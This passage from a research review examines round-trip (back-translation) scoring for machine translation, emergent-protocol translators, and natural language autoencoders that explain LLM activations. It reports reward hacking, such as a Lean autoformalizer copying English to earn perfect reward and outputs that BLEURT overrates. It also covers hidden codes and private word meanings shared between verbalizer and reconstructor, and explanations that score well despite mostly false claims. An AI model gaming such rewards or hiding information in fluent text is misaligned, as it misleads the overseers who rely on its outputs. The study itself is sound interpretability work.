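Skorobogat and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models. This result comes from simpler trips, from English into one of seven widely used languages and back, and covers three models with two versions each. For six items without ties, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of neighbours. The match is impressive for so few models, but LMArena's users rate answers to their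 own requests and don't check whether the translation in the middle of a round trip is faithful.

To address the older criticisms, the researchers tested 60 difficult sentences, including some with idioms or ambiguous words, on the same eight chains. The models ranked similarly to how they had in the main test, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the category of text. Both rankings come from round trips, so comparing them would not reveal a weakness they share.

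The researchers also inspected some translations by hand and found that strong models often preserve an awkward phrase instead of repairing it. They conclude that errors are more likely to reach the final text. This eases the worry that back-translators will hide a bad translation by improving it, but it doesn't help with overly literal translations. If a model translates an English idiom word for word and then translates the result back the same way, the original idiom returns, just as "tit for tat" did.

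*MAS-Bai* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from human readers. Bai is a language of Yunnan, in China, and its traditional Bowen script borrows Chinese characters, often for their sound alone. A character that a model has learned from Chinese text can therefore mean something quite different in Bai. When GPT-4o translated 100 Bai sentences into Chinese without examples, native speakers rated the translations 4.12 out of 5 for fluency but 1.84 for adequacy. In 76% of the sentences, GPT-4o gave a character its Chinese meaning where Bai used it for its sound.

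Zheng and colleagues added a round trip to their translation system. A second, smaller model translated each Chinese draft back into Bai. The system then calculated a score from embedding similarity and the overlap of important characters. If the score was below 0.85, the system revised its draft, up to three times.

Two bilingual researchers rated 150 drafts for adequacy before any revision. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the round-trip score (95% interval about 0.58 to 0.76). This is considerably higher than the sentence-level results for the major languages, perhaps partly because serious misreadings are common in Bai and easier to detect than small differences between good translations.

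The round trip also improved the final translations, from 12.87 to 16.23 BLEU. The smaller model had learned from 5,000 correct pairs of Bai and Chinese sentences. With only 250 pairs, the system reached 14.12. (The gain also persisted when the back-translator learned from different pairs than those the forward system consulted.)

Those correct pairs matter because the two languages share characters. If the forward translator copies a Bai character into the Chinese text, where it means something else, a back-translator that has learned how Bai speakers write the Chinese meaning will probably choose a different character.

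### What carries over to invented protocols

A correlation between round-trip scores and quality in the systems studied can disappear when different kinds of systems are added. The toy protocol illustrates this, assuming that all four scenes are equally common and that a person who reads the English tries to pick the right scene, guessing if several fit. Each forward translator has a back-translator that uses the same dictionary.

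| Forward translator | Text for *ki* | Reader picks the right scene | Messages that return intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "red square" | 100% | 100% |
| Colour only | "red" | 50% | 50% |
| Vague | "a shape" | 25% | 25% |
| Completely wrong dictionary | "blue circle" | 0% | 100% |
| Another completely wrong dictionary | "blue square" | 0% | 100% |

Among the correct, colour-only and vague translators, the correlation between the last two columns is exactly 1. Adding one translator with a completely wrong dictionary lowers it to 0.23, and adding both lowers it to 0. The translators that leave things out are like the statistical systems that deleted unknown words, because whatever they omit is missing for both the reader and the back-translator. The translators with wrong dictionaries are like the systems that copied unknown words.

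In machine translation, developers can usually rule out wrong dictionaries before running a round trip. They train each direction on human-translated sentences and can test each direction separately. A French system that consistently confused "red" with "blue" would fail such a test. Nearly all the high correlations come from systems with this kind of independent support. The Bai back-translator also had it, on a small scale.

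Translators of invented protocols usually have no such support, and knowing English well does not make up for its absence. GPT-4o, for example, wrote fluent Chinese when translating from Bai but misread most of the sentences. A protocol whose symbols happen to resemble English words could mislead a translator in the same way.

The formula for predicting forward scores doesn't transfer directly either. Zhuo and colleagues fitted it to translations with known scores. They recommend checking its predictions on a small set of correct translations when a new language has little data. For an invented protocol, a tester would have to build that set from records of what the speaker saw and what the listener did.

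## Translators trained on the round trip

Back-translation training doesn't require messages paired with correct translations, and it has produced readable English from invented protocols. But translators trained this way can learn to recover messages without translating them.

### The training algorithm

Developers start with a collection of messages and a separate collection of English texts. Kim and colleagues describe the usual method for human languages, in which one network typically handles both directions. For a protocol, the steps are as follows:

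1. Pretrain the network on both collections, so that its first translations are better than random.
2. Take a message *m* and let the current forward translator write a text, *F*(*m*). Train the back-translator to produce *m* from that text.
3. Take an English text *t* and let the current back-translator produce a message, *B*(*t*). Train the forward translator to produce *t* from that message.
4. Take a message or a text, delete or reorder some of its parts, and train the network to restore the original. This is called denoising.
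5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved translators.

In steps 2 and 3, the input is machine-made but the output is genuine. The forward translator is therefore trained to produce real English, and its translations can become fluent without becoming correct. Denoising helps with word order, because early translations tend to be word by word, and a network trained only on them would learn not to reorder anything. Kim and colleagues gave denoising full weight at first, lowered the weight to 0.1 over 100,000 updates and removed it by update 300,000.

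The algorithm strengthens wrong pairs as readily as correct ones. Suppose the forward translator renders *ki* as "blue circle". Step 2 trains the back-translator to turn "blue circle" into *ki*. When "blue circle" comes up in step 3, the back-translator produces *ki*, and the forward translator learns to turn *ki* into "blue circle". The outcome therefore depends heavily on which pairs pretraining happens to favour.

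Kim and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by pretraining one network on 10,000 sentences and another on 20 million. The first never became a reasonable translator, even with 20 million sentences of translation training, while the second reached 20 BLEU with only 100,000.

The two collections also have to cover similar subjects. When the researchers replaced German news with German political texts but kept the English news, the German-to-English score fell from 23.3 to 11.5. For Chinese, 1.7 million news sentences from 2008 to 2018 gave a higher score (5.4) than 28.6 million from 1995 to 2008 (1.5), probably because the newer sentences were closer in time and style to the English ones.

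Even then, the method has trouble with words that occur in the same contexts. One system translated a German headline about four maps that will change your view of Munich as "Eight things that can keep your way to the UK". The network had learned in pretraining that a number belonged there, but nothing linked the German *vier* to "four" in particular. Kim and colleagues say that back-translation can't supply this link. A translator for an invented protocol would have the same problem with colours, shapes or animals that occur in similar scenes.

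### Why the round-trip score repeats the training goal

The training minimises

loss = E[−ln *p*(*m* | *F*(*m*))] + E[−ln *p*(*t* | *B*(*t*))] + λ × (denoising loss)

where λ is the weight of denoising. The first *p* is the probability that the back-translator returns the original message, and the second is the probability that the forward translator returns the original text. The first term is thus a content check in another form.

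Let ℓ be the value of the first term. If the back-translator samples its output from its probabilities, the expected exact-match rate is the average of *p*, which is at least e^(−ℓ) by Jensen's inequality. A loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees an expected rate of at least 90% on the same messages, so a developer who has trained the pair down to that loss knows the result of the content check before running it.

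A high round-trip score on new messages shows that the translators have learned a general rule, but not that the rule is correct. For example, if a protocol has separate symbols for colour and shape, translators that consistently swap red and blue will still perfectly reproduce messages that combine colours and shapes in new ways.

### Protocols from image games

Levy and colleagues trained their translator on the round trip. Their agents sent six-symbol messages about photographs of everyday scenes, drawn from a collection of roughly 117,000, and the listener had to find the target among ten pictures. The researchers varied how closely the nine distractors resembled the target. They then adapted a network pretrained on English to the messages and a collection of captions, and trained it with back-translation and denoising.

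| Game | Distractors for a picture of a giraffe | Listener's accuracy | BLEU, protocol to English | BLEU, English to protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any pictures | 80.2% | 6.9 | 27.8 |
| Inter-category | Pictures from nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.2 | 26.8 |
| Supercategory | Pictures from the same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| Category | Other pictures with giraffes | 70.5% | 7.4 | 39.3 |

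The researchers compared each English translation with the five human captions of the target picture and counted only the best match. They also used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image. For comparison, they translated Chinese captions and messages from untrained agents. They scored translation into the protocol separately. They reported no human ratings or round trips.

The caption scores are hard to interpret. Messages from untrained agents scored close to zero, but none of the word sequences in their translations occurred in the training captions, so the translations were not normal caption English. A translator that wrote fluent captions for the wrong pictures would easily beat this baseline. A better comparison would score each translation against the captions of a different picture, which would show how much of the score comes from sounding like a caption.

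The same method scored 5.65 BLEU on Chinese captions, about the same as on the protocols, although it had far fewer Chinese captions than messages to learn from. A system scoring in this range can get the main subject of a caption wrong. It translated a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". Someone who knows Chinese can spot this error, but nobody can read the protocols to check their translations.

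CLIP scores provide more direct evidence because they compare the translations with the picture. The translations scored 0.176 to 0.191, compared with 0.151 for untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions. They therefore closed only 18 to 29% of the gap between untrained agents and real captions, and their gains over untrained agents were only 1.3 to 2.1 standard errors.

Even the published examples contain clear mistakes. A red and white bus becomes blue and white, a woman on a tennis court becomes a man, and a dog on a bed becomes a child. Levy and colleagues chose these examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are probably worse.

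Some of these details may not be in the messages at all. The agents used so few distinct messages that each covered hundreds of pictures on average. Levy and colleagues separately analyzed pictures that each showed one kind of object. For 67% of messages, more than half of the pictures sharing the message belonged to a single broad group, such as animals. That share exceeded 90% for only 23% of messages. A faithful translation would often be vague, like "probably an animal". But the translator's only examples of picture descriptions were full captions, so step 3 trained it to write full captions whatever the message contained. Levy and colleagues similarly suspect that a translation adds "and a mouse" to a picture without one because the translator had learned how long captions usually are.

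The scores for translation into the protocol have a different weakness: a translator could match many symbols by chance when messages are predictable. The Category game had the highest BLEU score but also the most predictable messages. All five published examples from this game repeat symbol 53 at least three times. The paper gives no chance baseline for this direction.

Levy and colleagues explain the method in an appendix, using the example of translating an English sentence into Spanish and back. They write that recovering the original would confirm "the translation's accuracy", but a dictionary with its Spanish entries shuffled would also recover the original.

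No published experiment seems to have translated a protocol message into English and back and then let the original listener act on the result. The one-way tests by Andreas and colleagues and by Lipinski and colleagues come closest. Yao and colleagues trained translators mainly to measure how closely a protocol resembled English, and they stopped training after two passes through the data so that protocols closer to English would score higher. Levy and colleagues suggest that future work let the listener judge the complete round trip.

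### Copying

A translator trained on the round trip can recover a sentence most easily by leaving it unchanged. Kim and colleagues show an example in which their Chinese-to-English system replaced one character of a Chinese sentence with "and" and left the rest in Chinese.

They trace the problem to the loss, which any one-to-one mapping can satisfy. Copying is particularly easy for a network that handles both languages with one vocabulary, and denoising encourages it by training the network to produce output in the same language as its input. Once the network starts to copy, steps 2 and 3 produce copied pairs, which train it to copy more.

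A small experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a network can reach zero reconstruction loss without learning the correct translation. They created two languages whose words were single letters, lower-case in one and upper-case in the other. The correct translation of "a" was "A", but copying "a" unchanged would also allow perfect recovery. The network learned to change the case in all ten runs when matching letters started with the same internal vectors, but in only two of ten when they started with different vectors. The loss reached zero in all 20 runs, including the eight that failed. The higher success rate came from the information about matching letters that the researchers had built into the starting vectors.

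In *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT*, Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023) measured the copying ratio, the share of words in a translation that come directly from the source, during training. On a small set of English and French image captions, the back-translation loss fell quickly while the copying ratio rose to a high plateau, so someone watching only the loss would have thought training was going well.

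To prevent copying, they added a small classifier that identifies the language of a translation from the network's first output. The classifier is trained during denoising, when the correct language is known. It stays fixed during back-translation, and the translator is penalized if its output looks like the source language. They apply the penalty only to the first word because each word influences the ones after it.

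| Weight of the penalty | English to German: BLEU | Copied | English to French: BLEU | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 87% | 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 42% | 24.7 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 25.9 | 14% | 39.7 | 6% |
| 1 | 28.0 | 12% | 42.7 | 5% |
| 100 | 20.7 | 12% | 30.7 | 5% |

The improvement is large for these related languages, where the network had apparently learned enough to translate but its training had not required it to. Too high a penalty made the translations worse again without further reducing copying. With a weight of 100, the network translated "a man" as *eine frau* ("a woman").

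The penalty helped much less with distant languages. It reduced average copying from 57% to 42% for English and Kazakh, and from 68% to 52% for English and Gujarati, but Kazakh-to-English BLEU rose only from 1.59 to 1.70. The system trained without the penalty copied in full a Kazakh sentence meaning "Actually, I have no objection", while the one trained with it produced a garbled word followed by "I have no idea". The system with the penalty also translated a sentence about people working in agriculture as "Their family members have been in the area for the past two years".

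This can be worse for a reader than copying, because untranslated Kazakh is an obvious failure, while a fluent sentence about family members looks like a translation. An invented protocol is likely to resemble the Kazakh case, because it has even less in common with English. Developers can easily stop a translator from copying protocol symbols by allowing only English words in its output, a remedy Kim and colleagues also list, but this still permits every shuffled dictionary of the toy protocol.

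### Details that captions leave out

A translator trained on round trips also has to preserve distinctions that the other language rarely expresses. The image translators that Chu and colleagues studied met this requirement by hiding photographic detail in the maps they produced.

Chu and colleagues also tested how much such a hidden signal controls the result. They took a map and a photograph of a different place, then adjusted the map slightly until the back-translator turned it into that photograph. This worked with practically any starting map, and the adjusted map looked the same as the original. Smaller adjustments were enough as training went on. The two networks had trained together, so as one learned to hide information, the other became more sensitive to it.

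Agents in image games may create a similar mismatch between messages and captions. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined the internal representations of agents playing the referential game of Lazaridou and colleagues. The speaker's and listener's representations of the pictures matched almost perfectly but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown. As another sign of this, Ben Zion and colleagues mention that agents trained on such games also perform well on random noise, which contains no objects. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents in their Category game relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size, because every candidate showed the same kind of object.

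Captions seldom mention camera angles. Suppose the agents use one message for giraffes seen close up and another for giraffes seen from far away, equally often. A translator that wrote only what captions normally express might write "a giraffe in a field" for both, and at most half of these messages would return intact. Another pair of translators could use "a giraffe standing in a field" for close-ups and "a giraffe walking in a field" for distant views. Every message would then return intact, and the English would look like ordinary captions, but it would give readers false information about what the giraffes are doing and none about their distance.

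Back-translation training probably encourages such codes less strongly than the image networks' training does. In the image networks, the error in the reconstructed photograph directly adjusts the network that draws the map. In steps 2 and 3, each machine-made translation is only an input, and the translator that produced it is not directly adjusted according to how easily the translation can be reversed. A code can still develop by accident. If the back-translator turns captions with "walking" into the message for distant views, step 3 trains the forward translator to turn that message into captions with "walking". Levy and colleagues did not test their translations for codes of this kind.

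Chu and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel to the map for the information it can't show, so that the networks are less likely to hide it in the picture. A translator could likewise attach a code to its English text for distinctions that English lacks. Developers would then have to make sure that the code didn't carry the entire message and leave the English text uninformative.

### Rewarding recovery with reinforcement learning

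Reinforcement learning can give the forward translator direct credit for texts that are easy to reverse. Several projects from 2026 do this with a method called GRPO. The system produces a group of outputs for the same input, and each receives a reward *R*, here based on how well the original returns. The training then calculates each output's advantage:

*A* = (*R* − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

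If only the first two of four texts return the original, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The training makes the first two texts more likely and the other two less likely, regardless of what they mean to a reader.

The method can improve real translations. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri had a multilingual system translate English sentences into one of six languages and back. The reward was chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. They then compared the translations into those six languages with human references. The smaller of two models improved in all six, from an average chrF++ of 33.5 to 36.5. (The paper lists the starting average as 34.9, but its six scores average 33.5.) The gain was largest for Dyula, from 18.0 to 22.5, and smallest for Bhojpuri, from 43.1 to 44.0.

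Attia and Fikri recognised that the round-trip reward might produce nonsensical intermediate translations, so they used separate language models to estimate how natural the translations were. The scores improved in five of the six languages. But their system had already learned from human translations in about 200 languages, and the training penalised it for moving too far from that starting point. The reward therefore refined a translator that already worked, whereas a translator for an invented protocol would have to learn what the words meant from the reward.

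The choice of reward mattered even for this system. When Attia and Fikri used BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge translations, to compare the English sentences, the reward rose rapidly but the quality of the translations into Central Aymara collapsed. The system had learned to produce outputs that BLEURT overrated, so a tester who relied on the same score would have reported great progress.

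Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, found a more familiar kind of gaming. Shebzukhov trained a small language model to translate mathematical statements from English into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. A second, fixed model translated the Lean back into English, and the reward was the embedding similarity between the original and returned statements. On held-out problems, the average similarity rose from 0.513 to 0.669.

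Some of the highest rewards came when the supposed Lean code looked much like English and the back-translator repeated the original statement word for word. This earned a perfect reward however bad the Lean was, which Shebzukhov calls reward hacking. The same back-translator also supplied the main test scores, so they had the same weakness. On one measure that did not use the round trip, predicting the correct Lean code in the dataset, the model became slightly worse, with its loss rising from 0.680 to 0.691. Shebzukhov considers this change minimal, but it is not evidence that the Lean improved along with the similarity score.

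Restricting what the back-translator sees can make the reward more useful. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents by rewarding them when another model can reconstruct the user's question from the record of the search. An agent could game this reward by copying the whole question into a search query. The researchers therefore remove the agent's final answer from the record and replace names in its queries with labels such as "location", but leave the search results intact.

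They then measured how often the trained agents answered questions correctly, which had not been part of the reward. Average accuracy was 60.6% for agents trained with the masked records and 54.5% for agents trained with unmasked queries and results. Removing the queries altogether gave 58.4%, so the masked queries still contained something useful. Agents trained with correct answers as the reward reached 60.1%. This is good evidence that recovery can be a useful training signal once copying becomes harder. However, the agents and the model that reconstructed the questions already understood English, so there was less danger of words taking on private meanings than there would be with an invented protocol.

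Another option is to drop the round trip and reward translations based on a separate model's score of how well they match the source. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports gains in all 13 languages it tested with such rewards. It also notes that Attia and Fikri did not compare their method with ordinary training on correct pairs. That comparison could matter a lot, because in Kim and colleagues' experiments, a system trained on 50,000 correct German–English pairs plus back-translated text beat one trained on 100 million unpaired sentences in each language.

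Translators can also game these direct rewards. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that some language models trained this way repeated the source sentence. One widely used scoring model rates translations from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. For an English sentence that needed a Chinese translation, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. The researchers then gave the lowest possible reward to any output in the wrong language and added points when the words of the source and translation matched in meaning. They used a language identifier that covers more than 1,600 human languages and an embedding model that covers over 100. No such tools exist for an invented protocol until someone has worked out what its messages mean.

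## Translating language-model activations into text and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published what is probably the largest test of the round-trip idea so far. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. An activation is a list of numbers that a language model computes while processing text. Each layer of the model produces one for every token (a word or part of a word), and later layers use it to compute what the model writes next. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls the translation into English and back a "round trip".

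Activations are a model's internal states. No speaker sends them as messages, and the model was never rewarded because a separate listener understood them. The two translators are still comparable to those used for a protocol, with the activation in place of the original message and the reconstructed activation in place of the returned one. A high score shows that the English text carries information about the activation. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a relabelling that the back-translator undoes, a weakness that applies to activations as well as messages.

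Activations are easier to translate than an invented protocol for two reasons. The translators start as copies of the model whose activations they translate, so they already connect such activations with English. Testers can also read the text that the model was processing and check many of the claims against it. Success with activations is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on an invented protocol, but if a false translation of activations scores well, a false translation of an invented protocol could also score well.

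### The two translators

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their forward translator the activation verbalizer and their back-translator the activation reconstructor. Together the two make up a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder is a system that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it, and here the compressed form is English. A round trip has four steps:

1. The model under study reads a text. The researchers record its activation *h* at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
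2. The verbalizer is a full-sized copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt in which *h* replaces the vector for one of the tokens, and it writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor is a copy that has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It reads the explanation and nothing else, and a learned linear formula turns its final state into the reconstruction *ĥ*.
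4. The researchers compare *ĥ* with *h*.

Training minimises the average squared error between the original activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*, E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

Training unmodified copies did not work well, because the verbalizer had never seen an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. But Opus 4.5 saw only the texts,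 so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained.

Reinforcement learning came next. The verbalizer wrote several explanations for each activation, and explanations with smaller reconstruction errors received higher rewards. A penalty based on the KL divergence limited how far the verbalizer drifted from the ordinary text it had learned to write. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trained on the new explanations. The final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

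In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though FVE rose, so a higher round-trip score did not ensure readable English. The later runs therefore depended on the supervised start for readable English, and on the penalty to help preserve it.

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a similar system, developed independently, for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev used it to describe 1,000 activations in text and turn the descriptions back into vectors. Of the 1,000 originals, the closest to each new vector was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev treats this result as a sanity check on the round trip, not as evidence that the descriptions are accurate. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles.

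To find out what the descriptions left out, Chalnev compared them with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labeled activations. The probes answered yes-or-no questions from the activations, and another language model answered the same questions from the descriptions.

| Question | Probe on the activation | Language model reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
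| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The result for language was close to chance, although training on multilingual text raised it to 78.5%. On sums with two-digit answers, a probe found the first digit every time, while about half of 50 descriptions gave the first digit and none gave the full answer. The descriptions were distinctive enough to identify an activation but left out information that it contained.

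### More informative texts with many false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated their explanations in five settings where they could predict what information an activation should contain. The explanations became more useful during training for all three Claude models they tested (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. These tests are useful for comparing versions of an autoencoder, but they don't show that an autoencoder is necessary, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five.

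FVE was less useful for comparing different autoencoders. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests. The models studied differ too much for a firm conclusion, but round-trip scores in machine translation were also misleading when testers compared different kinds of systems.

The researchers also had Haiku 4.5 split the explanations for Opus 4.6 into claims and check them against the original text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities such as people, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were often related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. During training, FVE rose and the writing got worse, while the share of false claims stayed roughly the same.

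When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a related false claim hurt it more than removing an unrelated false one. Both patterns were noisy. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that these patterns are expected if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. They add that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's reasoning.

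Correct details may raise the score so little because the reconstructor discounts details that the verbalizer often gets wrong. Suppose one detail, such as which king a text mentions, accounts for a share *s* of the variance in the activations, independently of everything else. The verbalizer names the right king with probability *p* and otherwise picks one at random. The reconstructor then does best if it shifts its prediction only a fraction *p* as far as it would if the name were always right. On average, naming the right king instead of a wrong one raises the score by 2*ps*, which shrinks as the verbalizer becomes less accurate. If *s* is 1% and *p* is 24%, the gain is about 0.005.

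In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much details affect reconstruction in the public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and recalculated the score. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the claims (1.6 to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because in a related control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

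Many of the details may never have been in the activations. Dingeto's probes recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts. If so, a faithful translation would be vague, but the verbalizer had learned from summaries full of specifics. Similarly, the translator that Levy and colleagues trained on image captions wrote full captions even when a message probably meant little more than "an animal".

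Denamganaï tested whether the explanations help a reader reject false descriptions. The test used about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true description and several rivals with one or two false claims. Different judges then tried to rank the true description first. Denamganaï scored the judges on a scale where 0% is the result with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking.

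A language-model judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the explanations, and 92 to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. Matching a description to the right conversation was much easier, with scores of 58 to 74% for Qwen. The explanations therefore conveyed roughly what a conversation was about but rarely its details.

Denamganaï also tested whether the model picked a multiple-choice answer because its prompt contained a hint. The conversation alone can't settle this, so the experiment included a second run without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the hint never appeared in the explanations.

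One way to reduce invented details is to train the system to reconstruct the source text from an activation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, then test whether a separate, fixed model can answer questions using the reconstructed text. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general content and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest alternative. But recovering what the original model read may not reveal what it was doing with that text.

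### Do the explanations contain a hidden code?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing them to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered FVE substantially, but both changes also delete information.

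Dingeto did the same with the public Qwen autoencoder and measured how much of the reconstruction score remained. The score is based on cosine similarity, and 0 is the chance level.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

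These results make it unlikely that much of the information is in spacing, punctuation or choice of synonym, but they don't rule out relabelling. If explanations consistently described recipes as articles about dogs, a paraphrase or a French translation would still be about dogs, and the reconstructor could still recover the recipe.

Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly, and private meanings did develop. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94 out of 1, and changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score. False words that the score depended on appeared in all five runs of the standard training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, the share of false claims that affected the score fell from 53–89%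 to 8–23%. The words had evidently acquired a private meaning between the original verbalizer and reconstructor, as "punk" did between Lee and colleagues' translators.

The public autoencoders show less sign of this. Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from a different model family did as well with the Qwen explanations as the reconstructor trained alongside them. Gemma's own reconstructor did better in some tests, but private meanings did not explain why either model's explanations were so poor at separating true descriptions from false ones.

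### Starting from false descriptions

A 2026 experiment that Denamganaï cites tested how much the explanations depend on the initial summaries. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's public code. Claude wrote the usual summaries for one, but for the other it was told to write statements that were related to the text but completely false. For example, one text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

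After training, the researchers ran both autoencoders on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and judged whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after supervised training | 21% | 0.08% |
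| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start ended with 99.3% of its claims implausible, but its FVE was almost the same as the normal one's. Reinforcement learning had made those claims slightly more plausible. In the normal autoencoder, the same training raised FVE but cut the share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds.

The researchers offer two possible reasons, which could both be right. One is that a few true statements are enough for a good reconstruction. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false, and each explanation ended with a paragraph about the last token. When the researchers trained an autoencoder using only these final paragraphs, it reached an FVE of 0.67. This suggests that the other paragraphs add little to the score, so they could be mostly false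 without lowering it much.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. A false statement about Portuguese fishing villages still suggests a text about traditional crafts. Claude's choice of falsehoods might also carry traces of the original text that a human reader wouldn't notice. To the extent that this happened, the false claims worked like a relabelling or a hidden code.

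In a more encouraging part of the experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 12% of training. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up limited space without carrying any information about the activation. A false claim that varies with the text can carry information, which may be why reinforcement learning doesn't remove it.

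The exact percentages may not apply to larger systems. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and the researchers trained on 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Even their normal autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, whose FVE was only 0.61. A language model judged the claims against the text, not against what the activation encodes. These limits don't affect the main result, because the same judge applied the same standard to two autoencoders with nearly equal scores and found about eleven times as many plausible claims from one as from the other.

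### Editing an explanation to change what the model writes

A tester can also check behaviour here, because the activation affects the model's later layers much as a message affects a listener. The tester would replace the original activation with the reconstructed one and compare what the model writes in each case. In their closest experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the explanation before reconstructing the activation from it.

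In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed an activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's real activation:

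*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and the edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Taking the difference makes the test easier to pass than a full behaviour check, because errors that both reconstructions share cancel out and the original activation keeps everything the explanation left out. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the output of Opus 4.6, though it worked for Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the words about the rhyme correspond to something that affects the model's output, but not that the whole explanation can stand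 in for the activation.

In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, and this made odd answers more common. The edit didn't insert the word "odd" or any number, so the effect is harder to dismiss as merely promoting a word.

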